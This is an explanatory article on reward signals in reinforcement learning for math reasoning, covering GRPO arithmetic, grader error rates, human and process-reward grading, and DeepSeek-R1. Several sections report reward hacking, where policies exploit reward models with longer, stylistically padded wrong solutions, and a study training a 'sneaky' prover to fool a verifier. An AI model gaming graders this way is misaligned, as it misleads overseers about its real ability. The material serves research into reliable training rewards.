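# Reward signals from automated answer checkers in reinforcement learning for math reasoning

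## How a grade becomes a training signal

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a grader scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Nobody has to write out an ideal solution first. The method suits mathematics because many problems come with a short stored answer, which a simple program can compare with the answer at the end of a solution. When an automatic check supplies the score, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, traces the term to a training recipe called Tülu 3 and RLVR's popularity to DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

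Rewards described as "verifiable" can still be wrong. A program that compares text may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers, and a language model acting as grader may accept a wrong solution. Training relies only on the grade to determine whether an answer is correct, so a mistaken grade changes the model just as a correct one does. The size and direction of the change depend on a calculation that converts the grade into an update and is short enough to do by hand.

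### One round of training

In each round, the model being trained (the policy) writes several separate solutions to the same problem, called rollouts. It picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random, according to probabilities it computes, so the rollouts differ, and some may be right while others are wrong. A grader then gives each rollout a reward, in the simplest case 1 for "accepted" and 0 for "rejected".

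Next, the training program compares the rollouts with one another. A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, after scaling. The program then slightly adjusts the policy's parameters, the numbers inside the network that determine its output, to make the tokens of above-average rollouts more probable and those of below-average rollouts less probable. It repeats this process with new problems. The main training run described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) had 10,400 steps, each using 32 problems with 16 rollouts per problem.

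The comparison within a group is the distinctive part of group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the average reward of the group as its yardstick, which saves a good deal of memory and computation. For rollout *i* in a group of *G*, with rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage is

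A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / standard deviation(r_1, …, r_G)

Every token in the rollout receives the same A_i. The original method also limits changes to the policy in two ways. Clipping limits how far a single batch of rollouts can move the policy away from the version that generated them, and a penalty discourages drift from a fixed reference copy of the model. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documents a widely available open-source implementation that now leaves the penalty off by default.

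### Eight rollouts, two of them correct

Suppose the reference answer stored for a problem is 1/2, and the policy writes eight solutions. One correct solution ends in "1/2", another ends in "0.5", and the other six are wrong. If the grader grades all eight correctly, the rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Each correct solution therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.43, or −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero, as they always do in GRPO.

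A grader can reject a correct solution (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive). The table applies the same formula to groups of eight solutions with different grading errors.

| Truly correct rollouts | Grading error | Advantage of accepted rollouts | Advantage of rejected rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | One correct solution rejected | +2.65 | −0.38 |
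| 2 | Both correct solutions rejected | None accepted | 0 |
| 2 | One wrong solution accepted | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 0 | One wrong solution accepted | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 8 | One correct solution rejected | +0.38 | −2.65 |

If the checker rejects "0.5", the solution ending in "1/2" gets a larger advantage than it would if "0.5" were accepted, because fewer solutions are marked correct. The solution ending in "0.5" gets −0.38, the same as the six wrong solutions, so the update makes a correct solution less likely. The formula cannot distinguish a rejected notation from an error in the algebra.

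If the checker rejects both correct solutions, all eight rewards are 0 and the formula divides zero by zero. In practice, the program adds a tiny constant to the denominator, so every advantage is 0 and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

A false positive makes the update reinforce a wrong solution. With three rollouts accepted instead of two, the wrong solution's advantage rises from −0.58 to +1.29, the same as that of the two correct ones, which drops from +1.73. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that for accept-or-reject grades, leaving the two brakes aside, the update from one problem equals the standard deviation of its grades multiplied by a contrast. The contrast is the average direction that makes accepted rollouts more likely, minus the average direction that makes rejected ones more likely. With *k* of *G* rollouts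 accepted, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k)) / G. One false negative lowers this multiplier from 0.43 to 0.33, so the policy learns about a quarter less from the problem. One false positive raises it to 0.48, which makes the update larger, but a wrong solution then supplies a third of the average direction that the update moves towards.

The worst cases are in the last two rows. On a problem that the policy cannot solve, correct grades would produce no update, but a single false positive produces one and gives the wrong solution the largest advantage possible in a group of eight. On a problem that the policy always solves, one false negative gives a correct solution an advantage of −2.65. These numbers are large because of the division by the standard deviation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that this division raises the advantages on questions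 where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. Some variants of GRPO leave it out. In the false-positive case, the wrong solution would then get +0.875 and each of the others −0.125, so the update would still favor the wrong solution.

One incorrect grade has little effect in a run with millions of rollouts. A grader that gives a false positive whenever a solution has a particular feature is a bigger problem, because each round of training then makes that feature more common.

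Groups without a signal are common even when the grader is perfect. If the policy solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, all *G* rollouts get the same grade with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For p = 0.25 and eight rollouts, that is 10%. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems for which another team had recorded how often an 8-billion-parameter Llama model succeeded in 64 attempts. They found that 44% of the problems would give no signal at eight rollouts, and 17% would still give none at 64. False negatives make such groups more common on hard problems. If a checker rejects 14% of correct solutions at random, the apparent success rate on the 25% problem falls to 21.5%, and the share of groups without a signal rises from 10% to about 14%.

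### Counting a grader's mistakes

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), a paper on testing graders before training, uses the standard definitions. The false-negative rate is the share of correct solutions that the grader rejects, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. Much of the literature reports precision and recall instead. Recall is the share of correct solutions that the grader accepts, so it equals 1 minus the false-negative rate. Precision is the share of accepted solutions that are correct.

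Precision needs some care, because it depends on the policy as well as on the grader. Imagine a checker that accepts 86% of correct solutions and 0.3% of wrong ones. From 1,000 solutions of which 250 are correct, it accepts 215 correct ones and about 2 wrong ones, for a precision of 99%. Give the same checker 1,000 solutions from a weak policy with only 20 correct. It now accepts about 17 correct ones and 3 wrong ones, and precision is down to 85%. The program has not changed at all. (A single index, J, which is recall minus the false-positive rate, does not have this dependence.)

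These errors make the training reward, which is the grade the policy trains on, differ from the true reward, which is the grade a fully reliable grader would have given. In the example with 250 correct solutions, the average true reward is 0.250 and the average training reward is 0.217, so the training curve understates the policy's ability. A grader that accepts too much has the opposite effect, and the curve may then rise only because the policy has learned to produce incorrect solutions that the grader accepts. Raising the training reward this way, without solving more problems, is called reward hacking.

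Nobody can observe the true reward in a large run, so experimenters estimate it with a better grader. In *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 training problems at each saved checkpoint, had the policy solve them, and asked GPT-4o, a much stronger model from OpenAI, to grade the results. They detected reward hacking in one run when the training reward diverged from the reward based on GPT-4o's grades. On a sample of 200 solutions, GPT-4o's verdicts agreed closely with those of two human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.933, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), which makes its grades accurate enough to reveal a large gap but not to settle a difference of a point or two.

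### Where the grades come from

A person can read the solution and mark it. This is the oldest source of grades and, at least for proofs, still the standard against which researchers judge the others, but it is slow. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues recruited 13 judges, all former contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad or finalists in their national selection. The judges took four weeks to mark 5,062 proofs written by language models. At that pace, they would have needed about eighty years to mark the roughly 5.3 million rollouts of the *DeepSeek-R1* run. Checking only final answers would be faster, but still too slow to be practical. People also make mistakes. Two judges independently marked about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them, from which Dekoninck and colleagues estimate that each judge errs about 5% of the time. Most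 disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error in the proof. Marking university-level work takes even more effort. *QEDBENCH* (2026) needed 48 evaluators with doctoral-level training and more than 1,000 hours of their time.

A model grader is a language model that grades a solution, usually with access to the reference answer. It can recognise that two differently written answers mean the same thing. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using fixed rules for problems that have a definite answer in a set format, and a model to match free-form answers against the reference. Running a model grader adds computing time during training, and Huang and colleagues considered only graders of up to 7 billion parameters because larger ones would slow training too much. In their hybrid system, a rule-based program graded first and a small model checked only the answers the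 program had rejected. Gupta and Joshi report that this still added 25.7% to the training time.

An answer checker is a rule-based program that finds the final answer in a solution, puts it into a standard form, and compares it with the reference answer. The prompt often tells the policy to put its final answer in a box. The checker takes very little compute to run. Huang and colleagues tested three popular checkers on solutions from a strong 32-billion-parameter model and found precision above 99% for all of them, but an average recall of only 86%, meaning that they rejected about one correct solution in seven.

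| Source of the grade | Cost | Speed | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Expert time, the highest of all | 5,062 proofs in four weeks with 13 judges | Overlooks a flaw; about 5% of verdicts wrong in Dekoninck and colleagues' estimate |
| Model grader with the reference answer | Extra computing on every solution it reads | Fast enough to use during training if the grader is small | Accepts wrong solutions, sometimes because of their wording |
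| Answer checker | Close to zero | Practically immediate | Rejects correct answers in an unexpected format |

The last two rows describe tendencies, which can be strong. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, in which a rule-based checker produced 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a language model grader produced 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. They also cite a trained grader with the opposite pattern, which accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. So it's worth checking a grader's measured error rates before assuming anything from its type. Neither kind of automatic grader can make up for a wrong reference answer.

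### Why the models are small

"Small" here means roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters, though *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs* (Dang and Ngo, 2025) puts the range at 1 to 10 billion. For comparison, DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion.

The choice is mostly due to cost. At each step, the policy has to generate hundreds of full solutions before it can learn from them, and this generation is often the main bottleneck, according to Hugging Face's documentation. Dang and Ngo trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four graphics processors (GPUs) within 24 hours, for $42. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) used six GPUs for models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Hugging Face's example script for a model of about 70 billion parameters requests five machines with eight GPUs each. Comparing graders multiplies the cost because each grader needs a separate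 training run, and ideally several, to show how much of the difference is due to chance.

Small budgets affect the results. Dang and Ngo's budget limited them to six rollouts per problem and solutions of about 4,000 tokens. Their model improved on one competition set from 63% to 80% within the first 100 steps, then got worse after 150 to 200. Most studies also use similar models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a model from Alibaba's Qwen family, and policies above 32 billion parameters are rare. Findings about "language models" in this literature therefore usually come from fairly small Qwen models, and they may not hold for the much larger systems that companies train with the same methods.

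### Right answers and valid reasoning

So far "correct" has meant that the final answer is right. A grader could instead judge whether the reasoning is valid, and the two verdicts often differ. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) gives an example. Asked for 15% of 80, a model multiplies 80 by 0.2 and reports 12. The multiplier should be 0.15, and 80 times 0.2 is 16, but the two errors cancel, so an answer checker accepts the solution.

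In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had mathematics graduate students mark solutions to 146 competition problems by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, both trained with rewards for final answers. The final answer was right in 80.1% of cases, but the reasoning was sound in only 39.7%. About half of the 117 solutions with a right answer therefore reached it through sound reasoning. On the problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, 13 solutions reached the right answer, none by a valid argument.

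Other measurements give a smaller gap, and its size depends heavily on the model. When Dekoninck and colleagues required a correct proof as well as a correct answer, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its accuracy and OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30%. Advani reports that models of 7 to 9 billion parameters used flawed reasoning in 44% to 63% of their correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Advani's figures deserve less weight than the human marking because language models did the scoring, and a solution counted as flawed if its average step score fell below 0.8, so one bad step out of four was enough.

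Gupta and Joshi note that whether a lucky right answer is a false positive depends on what the designer meant to reward. The grade is correct if the aim is right answers, but if the aim is valid mathematics, even a checker with perfect precision on final answers will often give false positives. Most RLVR experiments use the final answer as the standard, largely because it is much easier to check. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) presents automatic graders for both final answers and proofs. The answer grader mainly has to handle differences in format. The proof grader receives a reference solution and marking guidelines, but the paper still relies on human experts for all its main results.

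When only the final answer is graded, GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. The update therefore reinforces a false step if the solution still reaches the right answer, and discourages correct steps if the solution goes wrong only in its last line. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO that avoids this by scoring each step separately and giving a token credit only for the steps that end after it. That version needs a grade for every step, which an answer key does not provide.

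## Human graders who mark every step

People can read solutions and grade every step. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind made the first thorough comparison between feedback on steps and feedback on final answers for a task in ordinary language. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model, much larger than most policies in this field, on the school word problems of GSM8K.

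### From a labeller's mark to a reward

Candidates for the labelling work first took a test on four solutions for which three of the researchers had agreed on the first major mistake. They had to get at least three right, and 21 of the 91 candidates passed. In the main task, labellers saw the problem, the reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first major mistake, if there was one. A major mistake was a step that stated something incorrect, or one that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. One mark labels every step in a solution, because the steps before it count as correct and the marked step and all later ones count as incorrect.

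The budget was small, so the team chose problems that the model usually got wrong and had labellers mark three solutions to each. Some solutions went to two labellers, and the team threw out the work of four labellers who agreed with the others less than 75% of the time. That left 1,560 solutions to 530 problems, with 9,856 labelled steps.

The team used these labels to train a process reward model, a language model that predicts after each step whether the solution is still correct. During reinforcement learning, the policy wrote 96 candidates for the next step, the program kept the one with the highest predicted score, and the policy continued from there until it reached an answer. The team then fine-tuned the policy on the solutions built this way and repeated the process. This method, called expert iteration, discards the rejected candidates and has no negative updates like those in GRPO.

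Uesato and colleagues compared this with two cheaper rewards. With the first, the policy wrote 96 full solutions and learned from those with the right final answer. With the second, it learned from the solution that an outcome reward model scored highest. An outcome reward model also scores each step, but it needs no human marks because it learns only from whether each solution's final answer matches the reference answer.

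### Similar answers, different reasoning

To measure reasoning errors, human graders read 200 solutions with correct final answers from each of ten trained systems and checked whether each solution had at least one wrong step. At test time, each system wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote on the answer or a reward model picked the one to submit. The table gives the main results.

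| Training | Chosen by | Wrong final answers | Flawed reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
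| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two systems get nearly the same number of answers right, but the one trained only on final answers uses flawed reasoning far more often. In one problem, it has to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. It correctly finds six a day, then writes that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplies by two. The answer, 12, is right, so the solution would enter the next round's training data.

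The better reasoning in the second row comes from copying human-written steps, which counts as process-based feedback in the paper's terms but involves no marking. The marks made little difference. Replacing the outcome reward model with the process reward model lowered the rate of flawed reasoning from 4.4% to 3.5%. Reinforcement learning did slightly better with rewards from the outcome model than from the process model. Both differences are well within the measurement error.

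Uesato and colleagues found a likely reason. The outcome reward model's predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Recognizing sound steps was apparently easier for the model to learn than working out the answer itself. They warn that this may not hold in other subjects, because in school arithmetic a wrong step seldom leads to the right answer.

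Human marking was also least reliable on solutions with right answers, where it mattered most. Labellers agreed closely about the first mistake in the training solutions, which often had wrong answers (Cohen's kappa 0.915), but when they judged whether the reasoning behind right answers was sound, kappa fell to 0.34. A flaw that leaves the answer intact is easier to miss or excuse than the clear-cut mistake usually behind a wrong answer. If a flaw counts only when both readers saw it, the rates in the first two rows become 7.9% and 4.8%; if one reader is enough, they become 31.7% and 18.0%. The system trained on final answers does worse on either count, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

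### PRM800K: 800,000 labelled steps

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI made the same comparison with harder problems and far more labels. Their labellers rated each step of solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions, as positive, negative or neutral. They rated a step neutral if it was valid but subtly misleading or unhelpful. The labellers knew the final answer but had no reference solution, because the researchers did not want to bias them towards one method. For most of the data, labellers stopped at the first negative step.

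The work produced 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. After removing quality checks and unfinished items, the team had about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The published dataset is called PRM800K.

Most of these solutions have wrong answers because the researchers mainly showed people wrong-answer solutions that their current reward model rated highly. They chose these because each one exposed at least one mistake by the reward model. In a smaller simulation, with a large reward model standing in for the labellers, this selection method made each label about 2.6 times as useful. Only 14.2% of the labelled solutions in PRM800K ended in the right answer, so it has comparatively few examples from which a model could learn to recognise right answers reached by luck.

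Lightman and colleagues used the resulting reward model to choose among finished solutions and deliberately left out reinforcement learning. A fixed model wrote many solutions to each test problem. They scored each solution by multiplying the reward model's estimated probabilities that each step was correct, then chose the solution with the highest score. The chosen solutions had the correct final answer on 78.2% of 500 MATH problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, the process reward model reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting.

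This result seems to clearly favor step labels, whereas the two kinds of label performed almost equally well at DeepMind. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference to scale. Their simulation suggested that a few step labels work about as well as many final-answer labels, and that step labels become more effective than final-answer labels as their number grows. They had labels for almost fifty times as many solutions as Uesato and colleagues did.

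About 20% of those labels may be wrong, according to Gupta and Joshi, who credit the figure to the *DeepSeekMath* paper. That would not be very surprising, since labellers could qualify by agreeing with the researchers on 75% of test items. A reward model trained on such labels can evidently still rank solutions well. But the model that wrote the solutions never trained on the reward model's scores, so it had no chance to learn which mistakes the reward model misses.

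### Checkers with 45 seconds

Training can also make solutions harder for human graders to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on school word problems, rewarding only correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, though they still ended in the right answer.

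The researchers then collected 15,983 judgements from 75 contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution. The solutions came from different stages of training, and half were correct. The contractors could reliably tell which of the original model's solutions were correct. They were noticeably slower and less accurate with the trained model's solutions, especially on problems the model could not reliably solve, where a human check would be most useful.

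To counter this, Kirchner and colleagues had two models compete. A small verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A much larger prover was assigned to be either "helpful", and rewarded most for correct solutions that the verifier rated highly, or "sneaky", and rewarded most for wrong solutions that it rated highly. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on a mixture that included the latest sneaky solutions and reset the prover to its original state.

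By the last round, people could check the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the original model's, and the prover was substantially more accurate than that model. It was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax". The method worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth, the prover began to write nonsense, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool.

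People also had more trouble spotting the sneaky prover's errors as the rounds went on. This evidence is weaker, because it comes from a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month and may have got better at the task or tired of it.

No person marked any solution during this training. The correctness signal came from a program that compared final answers, and the small verifier pushed the model to write solutions that a weaker reader could follow. A readable solution is easier to check, but its reasoning can still be invalid.

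### Right answers reached by invalid reasoning

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on final answers. Four PhD students then read four of its solutions to each of 170 problems and sorted the flawed solutions with right answers into six kinds, by what went wrong.

| Kind of flaw | Example | Count |
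|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Divides by *x* without ruling out *x* = 0, but the solution happens to be *x* = 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Crosses out the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | Tests *n* = 1, 2, 3 and declares the rule true for all *n* | 21 |
| Miracle Steps | After confused work, suddenly writes the correct *x* = 1003 | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assumes a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case with the largest area | 18 |
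| Outcome irrelevance | Finds *x* = −5 where 5 is correct, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Many teachers would take off a point for the missing check on *x* = 0 and accept the rest, but Miracle Steps are more serious. The paper defines them as disconnected or invalid steps followed unexpectedly by a correct intermediate or final expression, with no proper derivation. In one case, the model solves a wrong equation, gets −827, and gives the correct value, 73, on the next line.

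The model may have memorized the answer. When Mang and colleagues made it respond without any working, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps, compared with 63% of those with other kinds of flaw. They acknowledge that this is a correlation, and the model may also be guessing well from features of the problem. In either case, rewarding the final answer reinforces the jump to it.

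Their remedy is a model that grades solutions against a marking scheme. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point scheme for each training problem, meant to accept any valid method but require a justification for each step. Gemini then used the schemes to score many sample solutions, and a second copy of Qwen3-4B-Base learned to reproduce the scores. This copy, the Rubric Reward Model, graded the policy's whole solutions from 0 to 10 during training. The control run used the same settings but gave 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

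The main measure was Verified Pass@1024 on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. It counts a problem as solved if at least one of 1,024 attempts has both the right answer and reasoning that Gemini graded as sound. The model trained on final answers scored 26.7% and the one trained on rubric scores 62.6%, or roughly 8 and 19 problems. When only the answer has to be right, the figures are about 58% and 84%, so rubric training raised ordinary accuracy too. Across the test sets, Miracle Steps fell from 175 to 50. Harmless slips rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to the longer, more detailed solutions.

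With so many attempts, the measure shows what the model can do at least once, which may be far from what it usually does. Gemini also wrote the schemes, supplied the training scores and judged the results. The students' marks provide some reassurance about its judgements. Of the 304 solutions they found flawed, Gemini flagged 295, but it also flagged 93 of the 555 they considered sound. It rejected similar shares of sound solutions from both trained models (17% and 16%), so a bias towards the rubric-trained model probably does not explain the gain. It's harder to tell how much of the gain comes from the marking schemes and how much from a strong model's judgement, because Gemini never scored solutions without a scheme in any of the runs.

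Of the solutions to which the small grader gave full marks, 17.6% also had flawed reasoning. An existing process reward model was worse at finding such solutions, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.38, compared with 0.69 for the small grader.

### When step scores are the only reward

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes human labels as accurate but scarce and expensive. Many newer reward models learn from automatic labels instead. Such a model can score every step of every rollout, so it is tempting to use its scores as the whole reward.

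*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on MATH problems in two runs that were similar except for the reward. In one run, a 7-billion-parameter process reward model scored the steps of each rollout, and the reward was the product of the scores. In the other, the reward came from an answer checker. After training, the policy rewarded by the answer checker solved 71.11% of GSM8K, and the one rewarded by step scores solved 31.16%.

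The policy had learned to exploit the reward model. On a set of hard problems, its step scores rose quickly while its share of right answers hardly moved. Agrawal and colleagues found that high-scoring wrong solutions were generally longer than low-scoring ones, had more steps and repeated certain stylistic words. A second process reward model, which had not been used in the training, gave the policy's solutions an average score of 0.03, compared with 0.51 from the first. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar case in which 43% of a policy's gain in reward disappeared once its solutions were reworded. DeepSeek had already kept learned reward models out of the reasoning training for R1, partly for fear of this kind of hacking.

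Step scores barely hurt a 7-billion-parameter policy, which scored 92.00% with them and 92.33% with the answer checker. Its size may not be the only reason. Its solutions could also be four times as long as the smaller model's, and its training changed only a small set of added parameters, which limits how far a policy can drift.

VeriGate addresses this by using the step scores only when the answer checker rejects every rollout for a problem. Otherwise, it is ordinary GRPO. Small models often fail every rollout. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy failed all eight on 45.6% of MATH problems.

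For those problems, VeriGate gives each step the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps. It then converts the sums to advantages by applying GRPO's usual formula across all the steps in the group. For example, two rollouts of three steps might have scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9, 0.2, 0.1. The sums are 1.8, 0.9, 0.1 for the first and 1.2, 0.3, 0.1 for the second, with a mean of 0.73 and a standard deviation of 0.63. The advantages are +1.7, +0.3, −1.0 and +0.7, −0.7, −1.0. The update encourages the two good steps at the start of the first rollout and the one good step at the start of the second, even though both rollouts failed.

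| Reward for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checker only | 71.11% | 39.80% | 15.10% |
| Product of step scores only | 31.16% | 14.20% | 3.61% |
| Product of step scores, only when every rollout fails | 71.00% | 39.60% | 25.30% |
| VeriGate's sums, on every problem | 67.7% | 34.00% | 7.23% |
| VeriGate | 72.10% | 41.60% | 27.71% |

Most of the improvement comes from the restriction. Adding it to the reward that had badly reduced accuracy brings GSM8K back to 71.00%, and the more elaborate sums add about one to two and a half points on these tests. Most of the gain over the plain answer checker is on AMC, a set of competition questions. On MATH-500, a GRPO variant that uses no step scores and doesn't divide by the standard deviation reached 44.40%, higher than VeriGate.

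Even flawed step scores can evidently help on hard problems where the answer checker gives no useful signal, though. In a separate experiment, Agrawal and colleagues trained only on 2,969 MATH problems for which every rollout had failed after a first round of training. The policy trained with the answer checker scored 49.43% on GSM8K, compared with 64.52% for the one trained on the product of step scores and 68.01% for VeriGate.

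VeriGate still leaves an incentive to seek high scores from the reward model on those problems. Agrawal and colleagues prove that a trick earns no advantage if it raises all the sums by the same amount or multiplies them all by the same factor. But adding a little to every step score raises the early sums most, because they include more steps, and so changes the advantages. Splitting a solution into more steps can have the same effect.

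### The price of a human mark

Marking every rollout by hand would be expensive as well as slow. Mang and colleagues paid their annotators $27.50 an hour, and Kirchner and colleagues allowed a hurried 45 seconds per solution for school problems. At those rates, marking the whole *DeepSeek-R1* run would cost about $1.8 million. Competition problems would take longer, as would whole proofs like those used to train QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model.

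Human grading costs much less when it is used to evaluate a trained model. The evaluation by Uesato and colleagues needed about 4,000 readings, which would take 50 hours and cost roughly $1,400 at the same rates. It revealed a large difference in reasoning between two systems whose final-answer scores were 1.2 points apart. This was good value despite the labellers' disagreements, because the answer checker could not have detected the difference. A few hundred human marks can also show how far to trust a model grader, as the students' marks did for Gemini. Using the marks to train a reward model is riskier, since a policy trained on that model's scores can learn to exploit whatever the labellers missed.

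## DeepSeek-R1 and the switch from reward models to fixed rules

*A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that early work on reinforcement learning for mathematics trained policies on scores from learned outcome and process reward models, and that researchers switched mainly to rule-based rewards when they began training models to write long chains of reasoning. DeepSeek made this switch between *DeepSeekMath* (February 2024) and *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025).

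### A reward model that learned from a rule

DeepSeekMath trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, using rewards from a second model built from its own 7-billion-parameter base model. A rule that judged solutions by their final answers labeled the reward model's training data, so the reward model learned to predict roughly what an answer checker would decide. During policy training, it scored 64 solutions to each question drawn from a pool of about 144,000 related to GSM8K and MATH.

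The policy improved from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. It also improved on Chinese tests, although its reinforcement learning included no Chinese problems. When the team sampled many solutions per problem, the most common answer was right more often after training, but the share of problems with at least one right solution did not rise. The team concluded that training had made the policy more likely to give right answers it could already find, rather than adding fundamentally new abilities.

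The team trained a large reward model to imitate a rule they already had because they wanted finer grades. The rule gives every right solution the same reward, whereas a reward model can score one at 0.9 and another at 0.6, and GRPO then reinforces the first more strongly. In a test with a 1.3-billion-parameter policy, this worked better than having the policy imitate every solution that the rule accepted. But GRPO also makes low-scoring solutions less likely, which plain imitation does not do. The comparison did not include GRPO with the rule alone, so the reward model's own contribution is unknown.

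Finer grades can also turn trivial differences into large updates. Suppose the reward model scores four correct solutions 0.97, 0.96, 0.96 and 0.95. The standard deviation is only 0.007, so dividing each score's difference from the mean by it gives advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. A difference of one hundredth, which may reflect only wording, produces a full-sized update. An answer checker would give all four solutions a 1 and cause no update.

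The reward model also becomes outdated as the policy changes, so the team retrained it on the policy's latest solutions, mixed with 10% of older data. This noticeably improved results, especially in the first round, but required maintaining and retraining two large models.

### Two rules for R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1*, which *Nature* published in September 2025, describes two main models. The simpler one, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, without first imitating worked solutions. According to the paper's contributor list, Junxiao Song proposed GRPO and introduced rule-based rewards for math.

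R1-Zero's reward was the sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward, weighted equally. The accuracy reward for a math problem was 1 if the final answer matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The model earned the format reward by enclosing its reasoning in a pair of tags, separate from the answer. Once every rollout for a problem uses the tags, they all receive the same format reward. GRPO cancels it by subtracting the average reward, so the rollouts then differ only in their accuracy reward.

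On AIME 2024, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and majority voting raised it to 86.7%. Some of the gain during training came in a jump at around step 8,200, when the team doubled the maximum length of a solution to 65,536 tokens, rather than from steady improvement under the reward. Much smaller models have since scored higher on this kind of exam. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 92.4% on AIME 2025 for an NVIDIA model with 30 billion parameters, of which it uses 3 billion at a time.

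The R1-Zero run used 512 GPUs for about 198 hours. DeepSeek puts the cost at $202,000, about a ninth of the earlier estimate for grading the run's rollouts by hand.

Neither rule rewarded clear writing, and R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. The team therefore began training the second model, DeepSeek-R1, by fine-tuning it on thousands of readable examples, and added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. In a separate test on a 7-billion-parameter model, this language reward left math scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores.

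### DeepSeek's case against learned reward models

DeepSeek says it keeps neural reward models out of reasoning tasks because policies learn to hack them in large-scale training, retraining them takes a lot of computing, and they complicate the training process. It also objects to process reward models in particular, because it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to decide whether an intermediate step is correct.

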